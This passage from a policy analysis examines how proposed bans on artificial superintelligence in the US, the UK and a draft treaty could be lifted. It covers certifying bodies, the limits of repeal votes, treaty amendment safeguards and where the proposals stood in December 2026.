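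Repeal of a ban is only weak evidence that the public strongly supports lifting it. In a legislature with equal districts and two parties, a party can win control with just over half the votes in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all votes (0.5 × 0.5). Those voters may have chosen the party for other reasons, such as its position on taxes. Legislators could also put the repeal in a large budget bill that few members would be willing to reject.

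A repeal doesn't require any scientific test. Legislators may hold hearings with the leading alignment researchers and then vote against their advice, which the consensus condition is meant to prevent. If scientists were split and the economy was doing badly, a legislature could lift the ban for the sake of growth.

A statute could supply the missing test for ending a ban by naming a certifying body. In one workable sequence, the body would publish its finding on the developer's safety case, the public would vote, and the legislature would then pass a law ending the ban for a fixed period. The certifying body should be separate from the agency that enforces the ban, because inspectors who would lose their jobs when the ban ended would have a reason to find the technology unsafe. Officials who answered to a president who wanted the ban lifted quickly would have a reason to find it safe. The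 Department of Artificial Intelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill would have both problems if it also did the certifying.

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament could bind its successors to this sequence. A later legislature could skip it by passing an ordinary law, just as Congress could skip the data-centre conditions. The clause would at least make the legislature do so openly, with the certifying body's finding, or the lack of one, on the record.

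A treaty could bind a government more firmly than its own law, because repealing that law wouldn't release it from its obligations to other countries. Scher and colleagues could move their suggested conditions into the treaty and forbid the Executive Council to amend Article I until a scientific body had certified that they were met. But the council can also amend the article on amendments, so the United States and China could delete the safeguard and then lift the ban. To prevent that, the treaty would have to require many more countries to consent to changes to the safeguard, which would also make a badly designed safeguard harder to correct.

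### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By December 2026 all of these were still proposals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their treaty. The data-centre bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The Los Angeles Times said the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. If that Congress doesn't pass the two American bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

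ControlAI had said that British lawmakers who supported its campaign would soon introduce its draft. Alex Sobel introduced his bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September, but its text may differ from ControlAI's May draft, including on how the ban could end. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law unless the government makes time for them.

Casar is already looking ahead to the next Congress. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview that Reason cites, he proposed a "skinny bill" only on that subject, which he thought some Republicans might support. He said it would stop self-improvement from continuing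 unabated "until we have better control on the situation". That is a condition for lifting a ban, but it doesn't specify how much control would be enough or who would decide.
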